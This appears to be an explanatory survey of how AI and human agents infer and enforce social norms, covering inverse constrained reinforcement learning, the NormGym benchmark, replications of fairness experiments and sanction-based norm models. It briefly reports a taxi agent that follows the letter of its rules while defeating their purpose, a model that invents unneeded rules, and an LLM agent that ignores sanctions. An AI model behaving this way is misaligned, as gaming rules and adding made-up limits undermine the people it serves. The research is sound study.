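Researchers who work on robots and self-driving cars study a closely related problem called *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as inferring the constraints that experts obey from records of their behaviour. The program usually starts with no constraints and finds the best route to the goal. If the expert took a longer route, the program marks part of its own route as forbidden and plans again, repeating this until the two routes match.

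Many combinations of payoffs and constraints can explain the same behaviour. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard approach, which is to assume that the payoffs are known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. Without that assumption, the problem is harder than inferring payoffs alone. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when a constraint restricts what an expert does, the expert's behaviour reveals less about their payoffs than it would without the constraint. For example, if a driver keeps exactly to a speed limit of 50, an observer can't tell whether they would prefer to drive at 60 or 160.

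Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to infer preferences and shared prohibitions together from the behavior of people with different tastes. In their grid world, one kind of walker likes grass and another likes rocks, but neither can cross water. The program receives ten unlabeled walks of each kind, sorts them into two groups, and estimates each group's preferences. It then marks a square as forbidden if doing so makes both groups' walks easier to explain.

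The program found the water, but also marked ordinary squares that neither kind of walker had any reason to visit. Over 50 repetitions, 87 per cent of the squares it marked were forbidden, and it marked 96 per cent of all forbidden squares. Allowing for different tastes improved the result only slightly in this test, since the figures were 86 and 94 per cent when the program treated all the walkers as having the same tastes.

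This precision looks much better than Oldenburg and Tan's 0.32, but the task is easier. The water physically stops everyone, and the program considers only squares that nobody visited. If even one walker had waded through a square, the program could not have marked it. People sometimes break norms, so a method that drops a rule after a single violation would miss most norms. Some methods in the survey allow constraints closer to norms, called *soft* constraints, which limit how often something happens on average.

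The survey also describes a method by Qiao and colleagues that could help with divided communities. It sorts the records into groups by how people behave, then infers separate constraints for each group. As with Shah and colleagues' program, which has to be told how many groups there are, a wrong number could split one community or merge two.

### When watching can't settle it

A newcomer cannot tell some norms apart by observation, however long they watch. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, give the example of a supplier who makes one item at a time for many customers, each of whom orders again as soon as they receive one. The supplier may serve customers in a fixed rotation or in the order they placed their orders. A new customer who can see only who is waiting will observe the same sequence under both rules.

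If the new customer can cancel an order and place it again, they can find out which rule is in use. In a queue they go to the back, while in a rotation their turn comes at the same point as before. However, they can learn this only by doing something an ordinary customer has no reason to do.

Huang and colleagues ask how hard it is to tell in advance whether a newcomer will be able to recognise the norms. They assume that the newcomer has a list of possible systems of norms and that everyone complies. There are two versions of the question:

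- Will the newcomer eventually recognise the norms whatever it does? A computer can answer this in polynomial time. It only has to look for two endless histories, one under the real norms and one under some other system, that look the same to the newcomer.
- Is there anything the newcomer could do that would reveal the norms? This is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general method.

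The second question is harder because the computer has to keep track of every situation the newcomer might be in, given what it has seen so far. With 20 possible situations, there are up to 400 pairs to check for the first question and up to about a million sets for the second.

The norms in this work can also depend on the past. Under the supplier's rotation, for example, it can be right to serve a customer today and wrong to do so tomorrow, even if the same people are waiting. An observer who assumes that a rule depends only on the visible situation would conclude that the supplier follows no rule.

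### Norms that drift, lapse or invite evasion

Huang and colleagues' norms change in a fixed pattern that a newcomer can learn. Real norms may also drift for no reason that an outsider can see. A newcomer who uses Bayesian updating and assumes the norm is permanent will be slow to notice such a change. Suppose the newcomer has seen villagers refuse other people's apples 100 times in a row, and then the village drops the rule. With the numbers used earlier, villagers would have to take 156 apples before the newcomer thought it more likely than not that the rule had gone.

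One remedy is to assume that any norm may change at any time. If this caps the newcomer's confidence at 99 per cent, about 13 apples are enough. But a newcomer that forgets easily will also forget rules that rarely apply, such as a duty that arises only when the river floods.

Cranefield and colleagues' observer would nearly dismiss an unenforced norm after seeing one violation go unpunished. If it assumed that people punish only a fifth of the violations they notice, an unpunished violation would reduce the odds that the norm exists by 20 per cent, while a reprimand would multiply them by about 20. A newcomer therefore needs to estimate both the community's rules and how strictly it enforces them. Oldenburg and Tan's villagers never punish anyone, so the newcomer learns only from people's willingness to give things up. This approach works for an unenforced norm as long as most people follow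 it.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, is sceptical of learning norms from behaviour and criticises a method by Scheutz and Little that infers people's obligations from records of what they do. The method assumes that nobody in the records was breaking the rules, and it can't distinguish a duty from a convenience. For example, someone who takes the lift to the tenth floor isn't obeying a norm against using the stairs. The results may also be unreadable, such as "if you visited state *x*, you ought to visit state *y*", unless someone has labelled the situations in terms that people understand.

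Alcaraz's own system starts from explicit norms. A learning program pursues its task while advisers representing different stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies in a given situation. Norms have exceptions, and those exceptions have exceptions, so writing the arguments by hand is laborious. Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts them from examples.

A program that was given written norms still found a way round one of them. Driving a simulated taxi, it learned to wait until evening, when it was allowed to drive fast, before going to pick up its passenger. It broke no rule and earned the highest possible score. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. A newcomer that has inferred a rule only from behaviour is at least as likely to do this, because nothing it has seen explains what the rule is for.

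Most of these methods also need someone to supply the list of possible norms. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could do this, since its training text describes many human rules. This would help least with local customs that nobody has written about, which is why *NormGym* (2026) tests newcomers on invented norms that are unlikely to be in their training data.

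## How well language-model agents learn and reproduce norms

A language model can recite norms from its training data, follow an unfamiliar norm stated in its instructions, or infer an unstated local norm from how others behave. A model that is good at one may be poor at another.

Current models are very good at predicting how people judge everyday behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 rated the appropriateness of behaviour in 555 scenarios, and its ratings explained 89 per cent of the variance in people's average ratings. Knowing general norms, such as thanking a driver who gives way, would not tell a model about local ones, such as lorries going first at a particular bridge.

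Learning the rule about lorries requires *normative competence*, the ability to notice sanctions, connect each one with the behaviour that caused it, and adjust that behaviour accordingly. The term also covers knowing when to sanction others.

### Fifty invented norms

*NormGym* places a newcomer in a simulated café with up to nine other agents. At each step, an agent moves one square or waits. The newcomer has to reach a place such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. All agents are subject to a hidden, invented norm. An agent that breaks it gets a red X for one step and loses twice as much as it would gain by reaching a goal.

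| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag, starting to the right |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts sit top left, green bottom left, blue bottom right |

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At least one of its neighbours doesn't know the norm either, so the newcomer can observe violations. After each step, the model writes down what it thinks the norm is. It then keeps the last version unchanged for six tests, three in the café and three in another layout, such as a bank or a library. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent can't comply by accident. *Joint success* means reaching both goals without any violations.

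| Newcomer | Goals reached, café | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four small open models | 3.0–49.7% | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm (25 norms) | 100% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

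GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule. Opus 5 succeeded in 67 per cent of the queueing tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21 per cent, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation, with 48 per cent to Opus 5's 30 per cent. What the models did learn mostly carried over to a new layout.

The human figure counts only the best of about four attempts at each norm, made by fifty people who tried two norms each. It shows that the tasks are solvable, but a typical person might do no better than Opus 5.

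A conventional reinforcement-learning program did much worse, even after a million steps of practice on each norm. Its best version reached 12.7 per cent joint success in the café. Without penalties, it learned to complete nearly all its tasks there but ignored the norm. With penalties, it waited on more than half of its steps, and in about a fifth of the tests it never tried to move.

All three companies have since released newer models, but nobody seems to have published *NormGym* scores for them by early December 2026.

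### Learning from other people's mistakes

The models' stated beliefs improved most after they were sanctioned for their own violations, less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. The stronger models improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, although they kept breaking the norm and being marked for it. GPT-5.6 Sol graded all these beliefs, including its own. People who were shown a sample of its grades agreed with about 70 per cent of them.

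In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that nobody may move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule and weren't sanctioned, but the model kept the belief until it was sanctioned for a move of its own. A Bayesian observer who expected agents to sanction only a fifth of violations would have cut the odds of the rule by almost 90 per cent after ten unsanctioned moves of this kind. The model's prompt included the last ten steps, which would have contained about 30 such moves, so forgetting can't fully explain the mistake.

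The design of the prompts may explain part of the pattern. The text and the model's memory both recorded sanctions on the model, but sanctions on others appeared as marks in the picture. A model that reads text more reliably than images would learn more from its own violations, even if it gave equal weight to all the evidence it noticed. Putting everyone's sanctions in the text would be a simple test of this. The human participants mostly reported relying on what happened to others, or equally on that and their own violations.

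The models also invented rules. Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules, and 43 per cent of the rules it stated had no basis in the real norm. In one case it described a queue correctly but added an exit route and several no-go areas. Such extra rules don't necessarily cause violations, but they can make an agent take unnecessary detours.

### Norms and mere habits

An agent could pass many of these tests by copying whatever its neighbours do. To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was doing this, the researchers took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the neighbours an irrelevant habit, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model still scored 100 per cent on six. It did worse on the two norms that forbid a particular door, and in one of these it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses. Copying therefore doesn't explain its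 success, at least on norms where it already had a perfect score.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, got a much less favourable result with other models. In their experiment, a newcomer, played by a small Gemma model, discusses exam questions with two agents who follow a hidden norm, such as writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the others refuse to share their reasoning. A memory of past discussions wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn the norms, even when Claude Sonnet replaced Gemma. The newcomer did better when a second model edited its messages to fit the community. With the best editor, Gemma 4 31B, the messages followed the norms about 69 per cent of the time on average.

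Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the community harmless habits of their own. The editing models copied these as well, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the most habits. Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it has no downside, so the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models didn't become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B as editor, both accuracy and compliance fell by more than half.

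The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. A red X identifies the offending move, while a refusal to talk could be a response to anything in the message. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a much stronger model than most of the editors. But the editors' mistake resembles the one about the 173 moves. To recognize that a habit such as opening with a sonnet isn't required, a model has to learn from members who skip it and aren't sanctioned.

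### Can training help?

*NormGym* fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, the model never achieved joint success. The best result, 13.7 per cent (seven of 51 tests), came from training it both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm.

Training on judgement alone raised the model's accuracy at judging from 53 to 80 per cent, but its joint success stayed at zero. None of the training made it revise its beliefs much after watching others. A larger model might benefit more, since this one reached less than a quarter of its goals before training.

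Most of the benchmark's simplifications make the newcomer's task easier than in a real community. The norm never changes, every violation brings an immediate public sanction, and the neighbours follow fixed scripts. In real communities, people often ignore violations or show disapproval days later. But real norms are seldom as arbitrary as a zigzag queue, so a model's general knowledge would help it more outside the test. The newcomer also can't sanction anyone, so the benchmark doesn't test enforcement, which is half of normative competence.

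### Repeating human experiments with AI agents

Researchers who want to know what norms a group of AI agents would adopt often rerun an experiment designed for people. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, argue that this is a kind of translation, because many things that people bring to a laboratory have no direct counterpart in a program. Their method has four steps:

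1. Identify what the original experiment studied and which parts of its design mattered.
2. Choose a counterpart for each part in the AI version.
3. Justify each choice, and state whether it copies the original directly or spells out something that people do without instructions.
4. Vary the choices and see whether the result changes.

The second step covers four layers. The table shows how Deck and colleagues applied them to an experiment on fairness.

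| Human experiment | AI version | Choices in the fairness study |
|---|---|---|
| A person's background knowledge | The underlying language model | Which models to use |
| A participant | An agent with a role, a memory and a language | The agent plays a college student and has a limited memory |
| A group discussion | Rules for exchanging messages | Agents speak in turn, for ten rounds by default |
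| The experimental procedure | An automated sequence of tasks | A bank balance in the prompt replaces cash |

Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran the original experiment with 34 groups of five students. Each group chose a principle for distributing income before its members knew which income class they would be in, a situation that the philosopher John Rawls called the "veil of ignorance". The options were to maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on inequality. The students first ranked these principles alone and practised applying them for money. Each group then discussed the principles and had to agree unanimously on one, or a random draw would determine the members' pay.

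The main AI version used Gemini 2.5 models. Deck and colleagues then tried other models from the United States and China, and separately varied the language of the agents' instructions.

| Groups | Average with minimum | Highest lowest income | Another principle | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (34) | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini agents (33) | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Other US models (33) | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
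| Chinese models (33) | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Agents using English (34) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Agents using Mandarin (34) | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Agents using Spanish (34) | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

The most common choice was the same in every row. The Gemini groups chose it 88 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for people, though with so few groups this gap could be due to chance. Changing the model or the language made a bigger difference, lowering the share to 45 per cent with the Chinese models and to 50 per cent in Spanish, where nearly half the groups failed to agree. Testing only one model in one language could therefore give a misleading picture of whether AI groups agree more readily than people.

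### When has a norm been replicated?

Deck and colleagues judge a replication by *explanatory alignment*, which means that researchers can trace similarities and differences between AI agents and people to particular choices in the translation, so a study in which the agents disagree with people can still succeed. That standard makes sense for studying AI agents, but researchers who want to use agents in place of human participants need more, including results that don't depend on whether the instructions are in English or Spanish. The fairness study shows that the model and the language matter but doesn't explain why.

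A matching result could also come from memory. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises this objection to an experiment in which pairs of language models were rewarded for choosing the same word and whole populations converged on one. The models may have known from their training data how such games turn out. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that recognising the game isn't enough, because agents must still adapt to the words others use as the game goes on. This defence is weaker for the fairness study, where a model that had read about Frohlich and Oppenheimer's work could repeat the students' favourite answer, a problem that using invented norms avoids.

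Choosing a principle also differs from having a norm. The agents in the fairness study agreed on how to distribute income, but none could then break the agreement or punish anyone who did. The experiment therefore replicates a group's judgement about fairness. To replicate a norm in the full sense, researchers would also have to show that the agents follow it even when they would gain by breaking it, and that they object when others break it.

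### Language models as judges of cooperation

People may also ask a language model whether somebody behaved well, and its answers could affect which norms survive. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They used *indirect reciprocity*, in which people help others partly because a good reputation makes others more willing to help them. The researchers gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone who helps or refuses to help another person, and asked whether the first person was now "good" or "bad". The descriptions included the model's earlier judgment of the person who needed help.

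Almost all the models approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing. They differed over people with bad reputations, where the theory of indirect reciprocity distinguishes four main rules:

| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |
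| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |

The last column comes from a simulated population of 100, in which the recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up. Members tend to imitate those who are doing well, and they all agree on each member's reputation. Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions were usually closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, the rule that sustained the most cooperation.

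The ranking changes when people form their own opinions. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is bad and refuses to help him, while Ben thinks Carl is good. Under stern judging, Ben thinks Ann is bad, but those who share her opinion of Carl think she is good, so people who disagreed about Carl now disagree about Ann too. With private opinions, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's judgements fell almost to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose judgements were close to image scoring, sustained only moderate cooperation but was much less affected, because image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation.

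Instructions can change the rule a model uses to judge others, though perhaps not in the intended direction. When Pires and colleagues told four models that their judgements could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. That shift would help where opinions are private but could reduce cooperation on a platform with shared public ratings.

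Later models have a similar weakness in groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses games in which three people decide whether to contribute to a common pot. The most robust rules in its analysis require a person in good standing to contribute if both the others are also in good standing, and to withhold if exactly one is in bad standing. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case. After hints about why punishment can be useful, they approved of withholding more often when both the others were in bad standing, but usually still disapproved when only one was. In the paper's mathematical model, such leniency leaves a cooperative group vulnerable to free riders.

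The simulations by Pires and colleagues assume that everybody consults the same language model and accepts its judgement. If people consulted different models, they would disagree most about people who refuse to help someone with a bad reputation, because the models' judgements vary most in those cases.

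## How groups copy and sustain norms through sanctions

A group has a common standard when all its members accept the verdicts of one language model, but many groups have no such judge. Their members learn what is forbidden by watching which behavior others sanction. They then sanction the same behavior, which gives others more examples to learn from.

Sanctioning within a group works as a control loop without an outside standard. Members judge behaviour by what the group usually punishes and act to bring it into line, but that standard comes only from their own past actions. Similarly, if every car's cruise control aimed for the average speed of the cars nearby, they might all settle on one speed, but it could be 50 or 150.

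In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) base a general account of norms on this kind of loop. People keep up a pattern of sanctioning because of the weight of precedent, and a behaviour is normative when such a pattern is widespread and encourages it. Each sanction discourages a violation and adds a precedent for punishing the next one. It can also teach people who hear about it through gossip. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations will therefore tend to keep their existing norms.

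Other designs do supply a standard. In *Normative Modules* (2024), agents look for an institution whose classifications the group treats as authoritative, and use those classifications to decide what to sanction. If everyone else follows the institution, no agent gains by using a classification of its own.

### The Classifier Norm Model

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) presents the Classifier Norm Model, a program that implements the loop through which groups copy and sustain norms by sanctioning. The agents play a Markov game in which they can zap any agent within range. A zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards reduces the target's payoff by 10 and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. The agents learn by trial and error and never see one another's payoffs or policies.

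The agents see a public record of sanctions. Whenever one agent had the chance to zap another, the record shows who the two agents were, what the potential punisher saw just beforehand, and whether it zapped. Zapping counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval.

Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene *c* and estimates the probability Ψ(*c*) that a zap will follow. Training reduces the loss

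*L* = −(1/*M*) Σ [*z* log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))],

where *M* is the number of opportunities to zap, and *z* is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 80 per cent adds 0.22 to the sum if a zap follows and 1.61 if it doesn't.

The classifier then affects the agent's own payoff. An agent that zaps somebody gets a bonus α if Ψ(*c*) is at least 0.5 and a penalty β if it is lower. An agent that doesn't zap gets neither. In the main experiments the penalty was twice the bonus, so an agent lost more by punishing against the group than it gained by punishing with it.

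Finally, each agent learns a policy that maximises its ordinary payoff plus these bonuses and penalties. The policy receives the agent's own observations and the classifier's yes-or-no output. The agent must learn to punish what the group punishes in order to collect bonuses, and not to do those things itself in order to avoid zaps.

This is easier than it would be among people because the record links every zap to a scene. Wynn and colleagues point out that human sanctions are often just silence or avoidance.

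### Berries and pollution

In the first of two games, 16 agents share a field with 384 places where berries grow. They can replant them as red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Eating a berry gives an agent a reward of 1, or 2 if the berry is its preferred colour, which is red for half the agents and green for the other half. All of them would gain by agreeing on a colour, but they disagree about which, and each would rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour they last planted and tend to turn grey after eating, so the others can see who has been planting.

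In the second game, agents eat apples. The apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and cleaning both equally achieves nothing.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game ten times, and compared the results with those of the same learning program without a classifier. With the classifier, the leading colour covered more than half the field on average, and total payoff rose even after subtracting the harm done by zaps. In the pollution game, the agents concentrated on one kind of pollution, and total payoff also rose. These totals exclude the bonuses.

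The results varied a lot between runs, which matters because berry growth rises faster than coverage. Compared with an equal mixture of the three colours, berries grow only an eighth faster when one colour covers half the field and the other two share the rest, but about twice as fast when one colour covers 80 per cent.

The agents achieved this without zapping less. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game. Instead, the agents became more likely to zap a grey agent, or one planting the second most common colour, than one planting the leading colour. In an earlier version of the game, agents learned to recolour berries rapidly so that others wouldn't take them for free riders. The researchers then changed the rules so that agents in a nearly uniform field turned grey less often.

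Vinitsky and colleagues also altered parts of the model and ran the pollution game ten times with each change. Agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as agents with the public record. Setting both the bonus and the penalty to 0.9 reduced total payoff slightly. That test doesn't isolate the effect of making them equal, because it also cut the penalty from 2 to less than the value of an apple. An agent could then profit by zapping a blameless rival to get at its apple.

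### How an accident becomes a norm

At the start of training the agents act at random, so their zaps follow no rule. The way the loss is weighted helps explain how a norm can still emerge. Because zaps are rare, the program averages the loss separately over zaps and over cases where agents held fire, then weights the two averages equally. As a result, Ψ(*c*) rises above 0.5 whenever a scene leads to zaps more often than average, even if zaps are still rare in that scene.

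Suppose agents meet equal numbers of red and blue planters, and happen to zap 6 per cent of the red ones and 4 per cent of the blue ones. Red planters then account for 60 per cent of the zaps but only 49.5 per cent of the times agents did not zap. The classifier's estimate is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.495), or about 0.55, for red and about 0.44 for blue. In the berry game the bonus was 0.2 and the penalty 0.4, so agents now gain 0.2 by zapping a red planter and lose 0.4 by zapping a blue one, even though they had rarely zapped either colour.

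The gap will be wider in the next record, which increases the classifiers' confidence and widens the gap further. Vinitsky and colleagues call this positive feedback a bandwagon effect, and *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes the effect as runaway.

Once most agents plant blue, the same sanctions produce negative feedback. Other agents zap an agent that switches to red, and two zaps in quick succession take away as much payoff as ten blue berries provide. An agent that zaps blue planters incurs the penalty. In the runs that came close to a single colour, planting changed little late in training, although one run fell back into free riding.

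### A blue field that nobody wanted

Some groups settled on blue even though it is nobody's favourite. The table shows why this outcome is bad but hard to leave. It gives the payoff each kind of agent would get from eating an equal share of what grows, with total growth in an equal mixture set to 1 unit per agent. It ignores time spent planting and harm from zaps.

| Field | Agents who like red | Agents who like green |
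|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 |
| All red | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 6 |

A field of one colour grows three times as fast as a mixed field, so even an all-blue field more than doubles everyone's payoff. Changing it to red would double the payoff again for half the agents and harm nobody in the long run. But an agent that replants one spot as red gets a berry that hardly ever grows back, and the agent will probably be zapped.

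Chance starting conditions can matter just as much without a classifier. *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* (Helbing, Yu and colleagues, 2014) simulates a population in which 80 per cent prefer one behaviour and 20 per cent another. People gain 1 by matching their partner and 0.5 by doing what they prefer. When the minority began by following its preference 90 per cent of the time and the majority only 25 per cent, about 78 per cent of the population started out doing what the minority preferred, and that behaviour took over. Average payoff still rose from its initial level, though less than when the majority's behaviour took over.

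Helbing and colleagues count any common behaviour as a norm, with or without sanctions. When they added punishment, people spread a norm more effectively by pressing others to act as they themselves did than by pressing for what they privately preferred. So someone who plants blue only to avoid trouble, and punishes others for not doing so, does more to spread blue planting than a sincere person would.

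### Forgetting what is forbidden

In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When they kept training it in the pollution game, total payoff rose sharply but soon fell.

The likely reason is that once zaps have taught the agents not to free ride, their classifiers train only on scenes without free riding. Neural networks can forget what they learned earlier when their training data changes like this, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. When an agent tries free riding again, the other agents' classifiers no longer flag it, and the behaviour comes back.

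Vinitsky and colleagues couldn't confirm this explanation, and they suggest another. Agents still occasionally zap at random, and once the free riders have gone, these zaps hit cooperators. The classifier may then learn that the group punishes cooperation. If everybody cooperates, cooperators account for all the zaps and all the cases where agents hold fire, so the equal weighting moves the estimate for them towards 0.5, the level at which zapping them starts to earn a bonus.

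Stopping the classifier's training is a major limitation in a model of how groups sustain norms by themselves. The researchers decided when the agents had learned enough, and after that the agents could change their behavior but not what they regarded as a violation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a loop can select a norm than that it can maintain one indefinitely.

Bayesian learners such as Oldenburg and Tan's villagers are less prone to this problem because they also count compliance as evidence. Human groups might also remember what is forbidden through written rules or gossip about old offences.

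### Learning to punish before learning to comply

Agents also have to learn how to punish, and they can practice only when somebody breaks a rule. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to test whether silly rules, which bring no direct material benefit, could help a group.

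The agents learned in populations of 12, with eight playing at a time. Eating a berry earned a reward of 4, but eating a poisonous pink berry reduced the reward for later berries to 1 after a delay of 100 steps. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to tell which one had caused the drop.

Under a taboo, eating a forbidden berry left a mark that other agents could see but the offender couldn't. Any agent could zap any other, with these effects on payoffs:

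| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The researchers trained 15 populations under each of three conditions: no taboo, an important rule against eating the pink berry, and both that rule and a silly rule against eating a harmless berry.

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo, but they did under the important rule, and total payoff ended up higher even though every zap reduced it. Adding the silly rule made them avoid the poison sooner and more thoroughly. Late in training, they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than under the important rule alone, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden.

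The silly rule also temporarily raised total payoff. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage over the important rule alone in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The advantage in the sixth was no longer significant after they corrected for making ten comparisons. Their earlier draft, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), suggests that the advantage may have disappeared because maintaining a pointless rule is wasteful.

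The agents learned in a consistent order. They soon stopped zapping unmarked agents, then got better at zapping marked ones, and only after that ate fewer forbidden berries. This order fits the payoffs. Eating a harmless forbidden berry gives a reward of 4 and being zapped carries a penalty of 35, so a learner has no incentive to avoid the berries until others have learned to punish about one violation in nine.

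An agent that has practised punishing violations of one rule can use the same skills to enforce another, because it has to spot the mark, chase the offender and fire whichever berry the offender ate. To comply, though, it has to learn which berries to avoid under each rule.

To check what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues switched off their learning and put each one in a room with only a berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish and more reluctant to eat the poison. Populations that did more punishing early in training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was −0.79 under the important rule alone, but −0.39 and not statistically significant when the silly rule was added.

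The researchers chose the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them, so the experiment doesn't show how a taboo arises. In the Classifier Norm Model, the norm's content emerges from the agents' behaviour, but the bonus still gives them a built-in motive to punish. Both experiments therefore assume that agents are willing to enforce norms, which a full explanation of norms would have to account for.

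### Conformity without cooperation

The agents in the poison experiment learned to avoid both the poisonous berry and a harmless one that was also forbidden. They had learned to conform, which helped because the researchers had made the poisonous berry taboo. Conforming also helped in the games used to test the Classifier Norm Model, where settling on any one colour or one kind of pollution was better than settling on none. A fairer test of whether sanctions produce cooperation needs a game in which conforming does harm.

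In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) had groups of four people decide how much money to put into a common pot. Each unit contributed paid 0.2 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.8 and the group lost 0.2. The best choice for everyone was to contribute nothing.

Without punishment, people contributed an average of 0.7 units per round. When they could punish one another, they contributed 3.4, and low contributors received most of the punishment. Contributing the extra 2.7 units per round left each person 10.8 units worse off over 20 rounds, not counting losses from punishment.

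In a second experiment, new participants read the instructions and rated how appropriate each contribution was. They earned money for matching the most common answer, so their ratings reflected what they thought others believed. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Some participants also saw the record of an earlier group that had been able to punish, and the more punishment it contained, the more inappropriate they rated contributing nothing. The loop predicts this result because punishment in it supports the standard as well as the behaviour.

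The participants may have brought this standard with them from everyday life, where contributing usually does help. Abbink and colleagues also can't rule out that some of them held a personal moral belief that didn't depend on what others thought. In either case, people used sanctions to enforce a harmful standard, so the result still counts against the claim that sanctions favour cooperation. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) makes the same point in theory.

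Groups of language models can go wrong in a similar way. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents could punish cheats and anyone who failed to punish a cheat. When the instructions made the agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents who punished cheats were punished for disrupting order.

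Sanctions may not produce conformity if their targets don't mind them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one language-model agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on committing crimes. It was following instructions to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict. The agents in the berry games could not disregard sanctions in this way, because a zap directly reduced the payoff they were trained to maximise.

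To escape a bad norm, a group needs many members to change at once. Leibo and colleagues argue that one person can disrupt a convention, but establishing a new one takes a large enough fraction of the group to shift the rest. In the blue field, for an agent who likes red, a red place becomes worth more than a blue one only when red covers more than a third of the field (128 of the 384 places). Until then, the agents planting red would grow less food and get zapped for it. They would find no encouragement in the public record either, since it lists zaps but not how much anyone has eaten.

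## Control loops that revise norms to meet a system-level objective

The planters stuck with a blue field could all switch to red if somebody had the authority to tell them to. A town council has that kind of authority over its roads. It also has a *system-level objective*, a standard from outside the group that measures how well the whole system is doing, such as average travel time.

Once the council has an objective, it can run a control loop on the rules themselves. It monitors compliance and results, learns which norms help, diagnoses failures, revises a norm and repeats. This is harder than designing cruise control, where the designers know that opening the throttle raises the car's speed, because the council may not know whether enforcing a rule more strictly will make journeys shorter or longer.

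### Learning which norms help

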